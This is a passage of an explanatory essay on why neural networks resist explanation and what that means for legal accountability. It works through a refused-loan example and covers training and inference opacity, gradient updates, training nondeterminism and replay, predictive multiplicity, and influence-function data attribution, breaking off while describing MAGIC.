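# The limits of explanation in neural networks and what they mean for legal accountability

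## What it can mean to explain a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as the details on a loan application, into an output, such as an estimate of the risk that the applicant will not repay. Engineers choose the function's general form, and a training procedure uses past examples to set its many adjustable values, called weights. The finished network often predicts well, and its engineers can print out every number in it, but they usually cannot explain, in terms that another person could check, why it assigns a high risk to one applicant and a low risk to another.

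This matters in law because people have rights against decisions that rest on such outputs. European and United States law both require lenders to tell rejected applicants something about the reasons, and a court deciding who is responsible for a wrongful refusal will want to know what went wrong. Lawyers, regulators and engineers have therefore called for "explainable AI", but *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018) observed that very few of them check what they are agreeing to. A request to "explain" a neural network can mean several things, and a good answer to one such request can be useless for another.

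### A refused loan

Suppose that a woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank enters twenty facts about her into a neural network, among them her income, her debts and the number of payments she has missed. The network returns a risk of 0.794 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bank refuses everyone above 0.5, so it refuses her. (The figure of 0.794 comes from Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, where a loan risk assessor serves as the worked example.)

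The case is plausible, though perhaps not yet typical. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) grew out of discussions with United States banks about using machine learning, which includes neural networks, to decide on consumer credit. In earlier simulations, FinRegLab found that machine learning models could raise approval rates by as much as 4%. However, Górski's *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) reports that banks tend to prefer simpler models that are accurate enough.

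The twenty facts enter the network as numbers and pass through layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that acts roughly as a threshold. Its output then goes to the neurons of the next layer. If the bank's network has two layers of fifty neurons and a single output, it has 1,000 weights between the inputs and the first layer, 2,500 between the two layers and 50 leading to the output, for a total of 3,550, not counting the constants. This is tiny by current standards, since large language models have billions of weights.

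Training usually starts with random weights. The training software runs the records of past borrowers through the network and compares each output with what the borrower did. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) gives a common version, which squares the difference between the output and the correct answer. If the network returned 0.3 for a borrower who defaulted, the correct answer is 1 and the loss is 0.7 squared, or 0.49. If that borrower repaid, the correct answer is 0 and the loss is 0.09. The software adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this process many times. The engineers then test the network on borrowers whose records they kept out of training, and if it does well, the bank starts using it.

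The network outputs only the number 0.794. The refusal also depends on the cut-off at 0.5, which people at the bank chose. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar point about its own loan scenario, in which the employee who tells the applicant the result is applying a rule that more senior staff have set. Explaining the score therefore explains at most part of the refusal.

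### Five questions in one "why"

When somebody asks why the bank refused this woman, they may be asking any of the following:

1. What arithmetic changed a given weight during training?
2. Which training data made the network behave as it does?
3. Which facts about the applicant moved her score?
4. What steps did the network compute between her data and the score?
5. Was the refusal justified?

Engineers typically ask about a network's arithmetic when training has gone badly. This question has an exact answer because the software carried out the calculation, but that answer would not help the applicant. Górski complains that people in the applicant's position sometimes receive formulas and weights without an explanation of how these relate to their own situation.

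An auditor might ask the question about training data if they suspect that the network has learned prejudice from the bank's past lending decisions. Past borrowers whose records were used in training also have a stake in the answer. Tomsett and colleagues treat such people as a separate group, and note that deleting one person's record does not change a neural network's weights until someone retrains it.

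The applicant will mostly want to know which facts about her moved the score. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) divides this into three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases came out differently. Zednik argues that answering her need not involve looking inside the network, because she needs to hear about things in the world, such as her income and how income relates to repayment, rather than the variables that represent them in the program. This works as long as the network relies on patterns that people can recognise, but Zednik concedes that machine learning is well known for finding patterns they cannot.

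Anyone who has to repair the network, or vouch for it, needs to know the steps it computes. To adapt Zednik's example, if lawyers discover that the network associates a foreign place of birth with high risk, they may tell the engineers to remove the association. The engineers cannot do so efficiently unless they know which internal variables carry it. Regulators also ask about the steps. According to *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, an overarching requirement of the guidance on banks' models is that it must be possible to explain how a model arrived at an outcome. The paper adds that deep neural networks, those with many layers, may have difficulty meeting this requirement if it is read strictly.

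A court has to decide whether the refusal was justified, and information about the network cannot settle that question alone. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) distinguishes an explanation, which picks out the main reasons or factors that led to a decision, from a justification, which also shows why the decision was right. In one of Górski's examples, an applicant learns that being 55 years old contributed 40% towards her rejection. That explanation might be accurate, and it might also be her best evidence that the bank discriminated against her.

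Górski concludes that consumers should get a justification, meaning an argument that connects the facts of the case to the relevant legal and contractual provisions. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), which is about the exercise of power more generally, gives a reason to require more than this, which is that people may need an explanation most when the decision was not justified. This seems right for the refused applicant. If the bank could offer any respectable argument for refusing her, even one unrelated to her score, it could defend many bad refusals.

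The usual terms do not consistently distinguish these questions, so it is safer to state the question itself. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how it did so, and they note that the United States standards agency NIST uses the two words the other way round.

### Training-opacity and inference-opacity

Some of the five questions are hard even for experts with full access to the network. *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque when they cannot say how, in general, its weights resulted from the training data. Søgaard compares the missing explanations to two reasons a doctor might give for a cancer diagnosis. The doctor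 can point to a patch on the scan that looks like a tumour, which is like explaining inference, or say that the symptoms match those of earlier patients who had the disease, which is like explaining training. In the loan case, inference-opacity makes it hard to say which facts moved the score and by what steps, while training-opacity makes it hard to say which past borrowers shaped the network.

Both definitions are about experts, so they omit much of what people mean when they complain that a system is a black box. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) cites Jenna Burrell's older list, in which opacity can come from scale and complexity, technical illiteracy, or corporate or state secrecy. It is a real problem if a bank will not disclose its network or an applicant cannot read code, but disclosure or a patient adviser could in principle solve it. Søgaard's two kinds of opacity would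 remain even after the bank had disclosed everything.

Textbooks explain how neural networks are trained, but experts cannot retrace how training led from these particular borrowers to these particular weights. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) describes the training procedure as transparent and notes that students in a first course often have to program it themselves. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) describes the finished network as fully transparent mathematically, and attributes its opacity to the fact that its formula generally has no intelligible interpretation in terms of its subject matter, which here would be borrowers and debts.

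### A test for the sources of opacity

Søgaard then asks which features of neural networks produce the two kinds of opacity, and considers five that other writers have blamed. Networks are large. They are continuous, meaning they calculate with quantities that vary smoothly. They are nonlinear, so a change in the input need not produce a proportional change in the output. They are "instrumental", in that their inner values have no defined meaning. They are also trained incrementally, on small batches of data taken in a random order.

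To find out which features make a neural network opaque, Søgaard starts from a model that everyone accepts as transparent, adds one feature, and asks whether the model has become opaque. He uses two starting models: a small decision tree, which is a short set of nested if-then rules, and a small Naive Bayes classifier, which combines simple probabilities estimated from the data. He adds features to a transparent model rather than removing them from a network because opacity may have more than one source. If it has two, removing either one will leave the network as opaque as before, and we would wrongly conclude that neither causes opacity.

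Continuity, nonlinearity and inner values without a defined meaning do not by themselves make a model hard to understand. People easily follow small Naive Bayes models, which are continuous, and small decision trees, which are nonlinear. A tree that branches on an inner value such as mass, computed as volume times density, is no harder to read than one that uses volume and density separately.

Size can make a model inference-opaque, but not training-opaque. Nobody can follow a decision tree with a million nested rules. A huge Naive Bayes model is also inference-opaque, but each of its numbers is still easy to trace to the data, since it summarises how often something occurred there.

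Incremental training gives the opposite result in a network with only two weights. The network is not inference-opaque, because anyone can see how it turns an input into an output. But it is training-opaque, because thousands or millions of examples may have moved each weight, some of them several times, and the final values can depend on the order of the examples, which engineers often do not record. Søgaard exempts incremental methods that provably reach the same result whatever the order. He also argues that training history cannot affect inference-opacity. A random draw of starting weights could, though it is extremely unlikely, produce exactly the network that training would have produced. The two networks would be equally hard to read, although one of them has no training history.

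One objection is that Søgaard considers the features one at a time, when the problem with neural networks may be that they have all five at once. He replies first that many networks lack at least one of the five, and that other methods, such as online random forests (large collections of decision trees that grow as data arrive), are also large, instrumental and incremental, yet people often count them as transparent. Second, he has found no example in the literature of a small model that is inference-opaque, however it was trained.

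The second reply is better. The first is hard to reconcile with his own finding about size, since a very large forest ought to be inference-opaque on his account, and a small one lacks the combination that the objection is about. Neither reply shows that size is all that matters. Søgaard says he has no proof of that, and he allows that depth adds complexity because it creates more interactions. Zednik emphasizes these interactions, arguing that even someone who knows every parameter value will find it almost impossible to follow how the values act together, because they interact nonlinearly. Two models with 3,550 numbers each may therefore differ considerably in how hard they are to read. This hardly matters for the bank, because Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an estimate that people can take in about seven rules at a time, and even the bank's small network is far too big by that measure.

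A more consequential disagreement concerns training. Søgaard holds that the training history is both necessary and sufficient for finding out what led a network to its final state, although summarising that history would be a very large task. Stein and Raidl doubt that missing records are the main obstacle. Their broader notion of "learning opacity" covers everything about how the weights develop during training, and they point out that designers who have the data, the code and all the settings still often cannot predict even roughly how training will go. If they are right, a legal duty to keep training records would preserve evidence without ensuring that anyone could interpret it.

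### Local and mechanistic explanation

Local explanation is one of two types of explanation meant to get around inference-opacity. It explains one output in terms of its input, for instance that the applicant's debts raised her score more than anything else. Analysts produce local explanations after the fact, and these do not describe the network's inner workings.

A mechanistic explanation describes the steps a network computes between input and output. Researchers test it by altering those steps and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

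Either type of explanation has to be much shorter than the network if a person is to understand it. Søgaard compares this to summarising a long novel, in that the shorter the summary, the more it must leave out or smooth over. Shortening an explanation can therefore reduce its faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the network in fact computed. A bank could give its applicant a single clear sentence about her debts that was unfaithful, and she would have no way of telling.

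## How training changes a weight

Each repetition of the training procedure, called a step, usually changes most of the weights by a small amount. Anyone with the right records can repeat the arithmetic, but doing so rarely gives a reason that a court could use.

### One training step

At each step the software takes a batch, a small selection of the training examples, such as 100 of the bank's past borrowers. It averages the network's losses on these borrowers, then calculates a gradient for each of the 3,550 weights. A weight's gradient is the rate at which the average loss would change if that weight alone rose slightly. If the gradient is 2, raising the weight by 0.001 would raise the average loss by about 0.002.

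The software finds the gradients using the chain rule from calculus. When one quantity affects another through a series of intermediate quantities, the chain rule gives the overall rate of change as the product of the rates along the way. The software could instead nudge each weight in turn and run the batch again, but this would take 3,550 extra runs per step.

A simple example is a network with only two weights, w and v. It multiplies the input x by w and the result by v, so its output is v·w·x. Its loss is ½(vwx − y)², where y is the correct answer and the ½ cancels a 2 that appears in the next calculation. A small rise in w changes w·x by x times as much, the output by v times that, and the loss by (vwx − y) times that again. The gradient for w is therefore (vwx − y)·v·x. In a larger network, a weight can affect the output by many routes, and the software adds up the products for all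 of them. It works backwards from the loss to the first layer so that it can reuse intermediate results.

Once it has the gradients, the software changes every weight by the same rule:

w ← w − η · (gradient for w)

Here η, the learning rate, is a small positive number that the engineers choose. The minus sign makes the weight fall if raising it would increase the loss, and rise if raising it would reduce the loss.

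The gradient for a batch is a combination of the gradients for the individual examples. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) writes it as a sum with one term per example, each multiplied by a number that sets how much the example counts. Setting that number to zero removes the example. For any single step of this kind, an engineer can therefore calculate exactly how much each of the 100 borrowers contributed to the change in each weight.

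Many engineers use a more elaborate rule called Adam. It keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients (m) and one of their squares (s), and replaces the gradient in the rule above with m/√s, adding a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. This smooths out differences between batches and makes the size of a step depend much less on the size of the gradient. On the first step, after a standard correction for the fact that the averages start at zero, Adam moves a weight by almost exactly η whether its gradient is 0.5 or 1.5. Because the averages still reflect earlier batches, each change to a weight depends on those batches as well as the latest one.

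### The same example can push a weight either way

Suppose that the two-weight network has w = 0.5 and receives one example, with x = 1 and y = 1. Whether w rises or falls depends on v. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step goes as follows:

| v | w before | Output | Gradient for w | w after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.55 |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 | 0.35 |
| −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.55 |

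The top two rows have the same example and the same starting value of w, yet w rises in one and falls in the other. Both changes push the output up towards 1. The example determines that the output should rise, but whether w must rise or fall to achieve this also depends on the rest of the network. In the bank's network, a weight in the first layer affects the score through 100 later weights, and its effect depends on which of the neurons in between are active.

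If the software keeps repeating this example in very small steps, both networks learn to give the right answer. The one that began with v = 1 ends with w at about 0.83 and v at about 1.20, and the one that began with v = −1 ends with the negatives of those values. Both networks compute the same function because the two minus signs cancel.

The bottom row of the table shows the same symmetry during training. The networks in the top and bottom rows differ only in the signs of both weights, and they give the same output for every input, both before and after the step. But w rises in one and falls in the other. An explanation of the rise based only on the network's behaviour would therefore apply equally well to the fall.

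Larger networks have many more symmetries. Flipping signs works only with some types of neuron, but engineers can always reorder the neurons in a layer without changing the function, as long as each neuron keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. Søgaard points out that a layer of ten neurons allows more than 3.5 million equivalent orderings. A layer of fifty, as in the bank's network, allows about 3 × 10^64. If the bank retrained its network and happened to get exactly the same function, weight number 1,207 could end up with a different number.

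### The order of the examples

A network with a single weight w and output w·x is enough to show why the order of the examples affects the final weights. The weight starts at 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1, and the loss is again half the squared error, so the gradient is (wx − y)·x. One example has x = 2 and y = 3, and the other has x = 1 and y = 0.

If the software starts with x = 2, the output is 1, the gradient is (1 − 3)·2 = −4, and w rises to 0.9. The example with x = 1 then gives a gradient of 0.9, so w falls to 0.81.

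If the software starts with x = 1, the gradient is 0.5 and w falls to 0.45. The example with x = 2 then gives an output of 0.9 and a gradient of (0.9 − 3)·2 = −4.2, so w rises to 0.87.

Both cases used the same data, starting weight and rule. The results differ because each gradient depends on the current weight, and the first example changes that weight before the second is used. The example x = 2 adds 0.40 to the weight when it comes first and 0.42 when it comes second, so nobody can split the final value neatly between the two examples.

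In a model this simple, the difference can disappear. If the software goes through the examples repeatedly and the engineers gradually lower the learning rate, as they commonly do, w approaches 1.2 in either order, because that value gives the lowest total loss. A network with several layers has no single best set of weights. Even in the two-weight network, any v and w whose product is 1 work equally well, and an early difference can determine which pair training reaches.

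### Where chance comes in

Engineers introduce some randomness on purpose. If all the neurons in a layer started with the same weights, they would receive the same gradients and stay identical, so the software draws the starting weights at random. It also shuffles the examples. Engineers can make both steps repeatable by fixing the seed, a number from which the computer generates its "random" draws.

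The hardware adds variation that a seed does not control. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of a sum can affect its result. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a common number format. If a computer adds 0.000001 to 100,000,000 and then subtracts 100,000,000, it gets 0, because rounding removes the small number. If it first subtracts 100,000,000 from 100,000,000 and then adds 0.000001, it gets 0.000001. Graphics processors, which do most neural network training, split long sums into parts and may add up the parts in whatever order they finish. According to *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the software also chooses between several routines for the same operation, partly by timing them, and different routines add in different orders.

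Summers and Dinneen (2021) found in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* that such tiny errors do not average out. They trained 100 copies of an image classifier for each source of randomness while holding the other sources fixed. On average, two copies disagreed on 10.7% of test images when only the starting weights varied, 10.6% when only the order of the data varied, and 10.5% when only the rounding behaviour of a graphics library varied. The classifiers were about 90% accurate in all three cases.

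Summers and Dinneen then changed one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After three passes through the data, one copy had an accuracy of 41.27% and the other 30.85%. By the end of training they were nearly level, at 90.0% and 90.12%. But when Summers and Dinneen repeated the experiment with other weights, these minimal changes led to about as much variation between finished networks as any other source of variation did. Single-layer models, however, stayed close to their unaltered copies throughout training.

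Researchers have reported different results about when in training such a disturbance matters. Summers and Dinneen introduced randomness only after a certain number of passes, and found that waiting for 50 of the 500 passes hardly reduced the final variation. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that changing a single weight near the start reliably led two otherwise identical runs to different solutions, while the same change later did not. These results may well be compatible, because Kwok and colleagues disturbed the network once and then trained both copies identically, whereas Summers and Dinneen kept the randomness going until the end. Summers and Dinneen also measured the spread in accuracy, while Kwok and colleagues tested whether the loss rises on a straight line between the two finished sets of weights.

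Kwok and colleagues also found that networks already trained on another task were far more stable than new ones, although large enough disturbances still made them diverge. A bank that adapts an existing model may therefore see less variation than one that starts from random weights, but some variation may remain.

### Replaying a training run

Engineers can avoid all this variation if they control its sources and keep the right records. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists what they need to replay part of a run. Besides the weights, they must save the optimiser's running averages and step counts, the state of the random-number generator, and the positions in the learning-rate schedule and the data. They also need the original batches, matching software and the same type of processor. If they save only the weights, the replay can take a different path from the original.

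Xia and colleagues tested this on fine-tuning, in which engineers train an existing model further. In this case, the training adjusted a small set of added weights. They replayed 2,100 training steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and the results matched the originals bit for bit. Recording and repeatable arithmetic made training 13% to 50% slower for models with around 7 billion weights, depending on the length of the texts.

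The method is meant for customers who pay someone else to train a model and want to check the work. In one test, Xia and colleagues planted a false record showing no change to the weights at one step. Their checking program recomputed the step, found a change of about 0.085 in total size, and rejected the record. But spot checks can easily miss a rare problem. If a run has 200 steps and an auditor checks ten at random, the chance of picking a single altered step is 5%, and the chance of picking at least one of ten altered steps is 41%.

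A replay that needs the same type of machine is weaker than one that works anywhere. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.61 billion weights that the company Gensyn trained so that anyone could replay any step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same bits. Gensyn fixed the order of the data and of every sum, made different processors round in the same way, and replaced the processors' own random-number generators with a common one. It published the data, the code, a copy of the model for every hundredth step, and a digital fingerprint for every step. Training ran about five times slower than with well-optimised standard software.

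Rhyner and colleagues made each sum exact instead of fixing its order, since the order of addition does not change an exact sum. Their software checks whether the fast calculation is already exact and does extra work only when it cannot confirm this or when such checks seldom succeed. They trained a model with 8 billion weights for 200 steps on both AMD and NVIDIA chips and got identical results. Across three models, the method made each step take 12% to 61% longer for the larger inputs they tested.

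Large developers want repeatable training mainly because it helps them find faults. Qiang and colleagues report that industry is increasingly adopting it as standard practice, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a large language model from China, describes routines that make the whole process repeatable with little loss of speed. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact reproducibility is a solvable engineering problem rather than a fundamental limit. Its evidence comes mostly from running models after training, but the training systems above support the same conclusion.

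Søgaard attributes training-opacity partly to missing records, but a bank could make a habit of keeping them. The bank's network has only 3,550 weights, so it does not need a cluster of graphics processors, and repeatable training should take few resources. If the bank tells a court that nobody can reconstruct how it trained the network, the most likely reason is that it did not keep the records.

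### Equally accurate networks that disagree

A replay shows how training produced the bank's network, but a different seed would have produced another one. If the other network were equally accurate and approved the applicant, the seed would have decided her case. Such disagreement between equally accurate models about the same person is called predictive multiplicity. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) note in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* that it arises even when the models have the same design and training data.

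Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, introduced the two standard measures. Both start from a baseline model, such as the one that the bank uses, and a set of competing models whose error rates exceed the baseline's by no more than a chosen tolerance ε. This might be one percentage point. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one competing model gives a different answer from the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share of people whose answers would change if the bank switched to any one competing model. Writing h₀ for the baseline, h for a competing model and n for the number of people, the measures are:

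ambiguity = (1/n) · Σᵢ maxₕ [h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = maxₕ (1/n) · Σᵢ [h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

The square brackets equal 1 if the two models disagree about person i, and 0 otherwise. We may pick a different competing model for each person when computing ambiguity, but we must use the same one for everybody when computing discrepancy. Marx and colleagues give an artificial example with 100 cases and four equally accurate models. Any two of the models disagree on 50 cases, so the discrepancy is 50%. The ambiguity is 100% because the prediction for every case changes under at least one competing model.

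Accuracy limits discrepancy because when two models give different yes-or-no answers about the same person, one of them must be wrong. The models therefore cannot disagree more often than the sum of their error rates. If the bank's network is wrong about 10% of borrowers and the tolerance is one percentage point, a competing network can be wrong about at most 11%, so switching to it can change at most 21% of the answers. Ambiguity can be higher, since different competitors can change the answers for different people.

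Marx and colleagues measured both using models that predicted which criminal defendants in the COMPAS dataset would reoffend. With a tolerance of 1%, the choice of model affected the predictions for 44% of people, and a single competing model changed the predictions for over 17%. These figures come from simple linear models of defendants, not neural networks assessing borrowers. They are also worst cases, because Marx and colleagues searched all possible linear models for those that disagreed most with the baseline, which an ordinary bank retraining its network would not do.

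*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that the number of good models matters less than how far their predictions overlap, and that multiplicity may be much less severe than worst-case figures imply. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that in medical tasks, more accurate sets of models agreed more often, but some patients still received predictions that depended on the random seed.

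Yes-or-no measures can also miss changes in the score. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) therefore counts people whose estimated risk changes by at least a chosen amount. If a competing network gave the applicant a score of 0.60 instead of 0.794, the bank would still refuse her, but she would be much closer to approval. A lender that set its interest rates by risk might offer her very different terms.

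An applicant will care less about these overall rates than about her own case. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) proposes a measure for individuals. The lender repeats its whole process of choosing and training a model, varying the seeds and other choices it had no strong reason to make one way, and counts how many of the resulting models would refuse her. The measure is the share of models that reach the less common decision. If 70 out of 100 refuse her and 30 approve her, it is 0.3.

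Freiesleben and colleagues show that this share is a lower bound on the probability that such a process gives her the wrong answer. The right answer is the one the bank's own cut-off would give if applied to her true probability of repayment, given the facts about her. If refusal is right, 30% of the models are wrong about her, and if approval is right, 70% are, so the probability of a wrong answer is at least 30%. The argument assumes that the bank holds correct facts about her and has no good reason to prefer the model it picked. They also want the bank to draw the models at random, without regard to the individual, so that it cannot select ones that agree with its decision. They regard a high share as a ground for contesting the decision.

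Their measure can be high for two reasons. The models' scores for an applicant may all be close to the cut-off, some just above and others just below, or they may spread widely on both sides. The refused applicant's score of 0.794 is well above 0.5, so the first reason probably does not apply to her, but ruling out the second would require the other models' scores.

A bank can reduce the role of chance by training several networks and averaging their scores. Banerjee and colleagues tested such groups on language tasks and tables of data, in a system that sends doubtful cases to a human expert. Compared with a single model, a group substantially reduced the risk that wrong predictions would go unchecked, and it sent only moderately more cases to the expert. They warn that small groups may still disagree with one another, and that agreement does not show that a prediction is right. For example,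 a hundred networks trained on the same prejudiced lending records may all reject the same applicant.

### Can experts say why weights change?

Experts can, in a literal sense, say why the weights of a neural network change during training, though people often claim they cannot. Suppose the bank trained its network on 100,000 borrowers in batches of 100 and went through the data ten times. Training would then take 10,000 steps and make 35.5 million changes to individual weights. With the plain update rule, each change combines the contributions of 100 borrowers, for a total of 3.55 billion contributions. An engineer with the right records could calculate all of them and store the results on a memory stick.

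Experts can often explain training at a higher level too, especially when it goes wrong. During work on OPEN-1B, the gradients in the first part of the network suddenly became enormous after about 2,000 steps. Donaghy and colleagues changed suspected causes one at a time, including the learning rate and the order of the data, but the problem continued until they replaced the components that rounded the weights to a coarse scale. They concluded that AdamW, a close relative of Adam, had allowed many small gradients in the same direction to push the spacing of that scale too far. When they calculated the spacing directly from the weights at each step instead of training it, the problem went away. This is a good causal explanation of why some of the network's adjustable numbers changed as they did.

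The claim is true if it means that experts cannot summarize the whole history briefly enough to explain, in terms of borrowers and debts, why the weights ended up where they did. Søgaard estimates that such a summary would have to cover at least m × n² interactions for m batches and n weights, or about 126 billion for the bank. It would also be difficult because each borrower's contribution depended on the weights at that moment, and hence on all the earlier borrowers, and because the symmetries leave the direction in which a single weight moved without a fixed meaning.

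Søgaard disagrees with Stein and Raidl about whether a full training history would be enough to explain a network's final state. OPEN-1B also bears on this question, because its history is now public and can be repeated to the last bit. Donaghy and colleagues write that this lets an auditor be certain which biases the model may have. That seems too strong, because an auditor can replay the training to prove which texts went into it and that nobody slipped in others, but someone still has to work out what the network learned from them. Søgaard is right that the history can be made accessible, but access does not amount to understanding, as Stein and Raidl argue.

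If someone asks why the bank ended up with this network rather than an equally accurate one that would have approved the applicant, the complete answer may be that training used random seed 17 instead of 18. The difference was due to chance, and there is no deeper reason for experts to find. As Ilyas and Engstrom point out, no account of the training data can explain differences between networks trained on the same data.

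A court therefore has little to gain from asking why a particular weight changed. It would do better to ask the bank for its training records, have an expert replay parts of the run to check that the bank trained the network as it claims, and ask what results the same training gives with other seeds. Søgaard notes that nobody could do the equivalent for a human decision-maker, whose formative experiences are mostly lost. If the bank retrained its small network a hundred times with different seeds and 40 of the copies approved the applicant, she would learn that her refusal depended on the seed, which she could not learn from any of the 3,550 weights.

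## Tracing a network's behaviour back to its training data

We cannot tell how much a borrower mattered to the finished network from what that borrower contributed to a single training step, because later steps build on earlier ones. Data attribution is the main attempt to estimate this overall influence and so reduce training-opacity. Researchers ask what a network would do if certain examples had been left out of its training data or given more or less weight. In the loan case, an auditor might ask what score the applicant would have received if the bank had left out borrower number 48,213, or every loan from a branch that it later closed for misconduct.

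The most direct way to find out is to delete the examples and train the network again. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2026) describes the effect of removing an example as the gold-standard definition of its influence, but as infeasible to compute exactly because each example needs its own retraining. If the bank's small network takes a minute to train, leaving out each of its 100,000 borrowers in turn would take 69 days on one computer. A determined bank could manage that, but testing every pair of borrowers would take about 9,500 years, and there are even more groups of three or more.

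Language models are far more expensive to retrain. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) trained 270 copies of a model with 67 million weights just to check its influence estimates, and doing the same on a larger scale would have been too expensive.

### The influence function

Most methods avoid retraining by using calculus. Let cᵢ be the multiplier that sets how much training example i counts, normally 1 and 0 for a deleted example. Let f(c) be the output of interest, such as the applicant's score, from a network trained with the multipliers c. The influence function consists of the derivatives ∂f/∂cᵢ, taken where every multiplier is 1. Each derivative is the rate at which her score would change if borrower i counted slightly more. The first-order formula uses these rates to predict the effect of larger changes:

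f(c) ≈ f(1) + Σᵢ (∂f/∂cᵢ) · (cᵢ − 1)

Deleting a borrower changes the multiplier by −1, so the predicted change in the score is minus that borrower's derivative. For a group, it is minus the sum of the members' derivatives. Once an engineer has all the derivatives, predicting the effect of deleting any group takes almost no further computation. These predictions assume that the effects of individual examples add up. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) identifies this assumption as common to the main families of attribution methods.

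The one-weight network from the previous section, with its two examples (x = 2, y = 3 and x = 1, y = 0), shows how accurate these predictions are. If training finds the lowest total loss, the result is w = 6c₁/(4c₁ + c₂), which is 1.2 when both multipliers are 1. The derivative for the second example is −0.24, so the formula predicts that deleting it will raise w to 1.44, fairly close to the true value of 1.5. For the first example, the formula predicts a fall to 0.96, but the true value is 0. These errors arise because derivatives describe the effects of small changes, and deleting half of the data is a large one. Deleting one borrower in 100,000 is a far smaller change, so its effect is much easier to predict.

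### Why deep networks have no simple formula

The calculation above was easy because the loss is convex, meaning that it forms a bowl when plotted against the weights. Training should end at the bottom of the bowl, where the overall gradient is zero. If one example counts slightly more, the bottom moves to a new point where the gradient is again zero, and this condition determines how far each weight moves:

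change in the weights per unit of cᵢ = −H⁻¹gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient of example i's loss, and H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the bowl curves in each direction. For the second example above, g is 1.2 and H is 5, which gives −0.24 as before. The calculation doesn't require knowing where training started or in what order it used the examples, because every path leads to the bottom of the same bowl. Logistic regression, a standard credit-scoring model, is convex, so a bank that uses it can trace the influence of its past borrowers quite reliably.

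Deep networks break these assumptions. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that engineers rarely train them all the way to a minimum, and that the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. The assumptions fail even for the two-weight network, because the pairs of weights that fit its example perfectly form a valley rather than a single lowest point. The loss does not curve along the valley, so H has no inverse and the formula gives no answer. Where training ends in the valley also depends on the starting weights, which the formula leaves out.

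Researchers can adjust H so that it has an inverse, but Sindlinger and colleagues note that the result then no longer estimates exactly the effect of deleting an example and retraining. H is also very large, with 12.6 million entries for the bank's network and 10¹⁸ for a network with a billion weights. Popular methods such as EK-FAC and TRAK therefore replace it with approximations that take less computation.

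### Removing chance from the question

Even a perfect method could not predict the result of a retraining that involved fresh randomness. Ilyas and Engstrom make this precise by splitting the expected error of a prediction f̂ into two parts:

average of (f̂ − f)² = (f̂ − f̄)² + average of (f − f̄)²

The averages are over the randomness in training, and f̄ is the average output after retraining on the changed data. The first part is reducible, since a better method would bring f̂ closer to f̄. The second is irreducible because it depends only on how much the retrained networks differ from one another. Suppose the bank deletes some borrowers and retrains with many seeds, and the applicant's new scores average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A method that predicted exactly 0.70 would still typically be wrong by about 0.1, which is probably far more than the effect of deleting any one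 borrower.

Ilyas and Engstrom remove the second part by fixing the starting weights, the order of the data and every other source of chance, so that any change in the output comes from the change in the data. They aim to predict how one specific network would have turned out, whereas earlier methods estimated how a newly trained network would behave on average. This suits the applicant, because one specific network scored her, but the answer holds only for the seed that the bank happened to use. Repeating the analysis with several seeds can estimate the average.

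### MAGIC: differentiating through the whole run

In April 2025, Ilyas and Engstrom introduced MAGIC, a method that calculates the influence function for a deep network exactly. It treats the entire training run as one long calculation and applies the chain rule to all of it, so it does not need to assume that training reached a minimum of the loss.

The software starts with the finished network and calculates how sensitive the chosen output is to each weight. It then goes back through training one step at a time. At each step, it calculates how much the output would change if each example in that step's batch had counted slightly more, and then how sensitive the output is to the weights as they stood before the step. If an example appeared in several batches, the software adds up its contributions.

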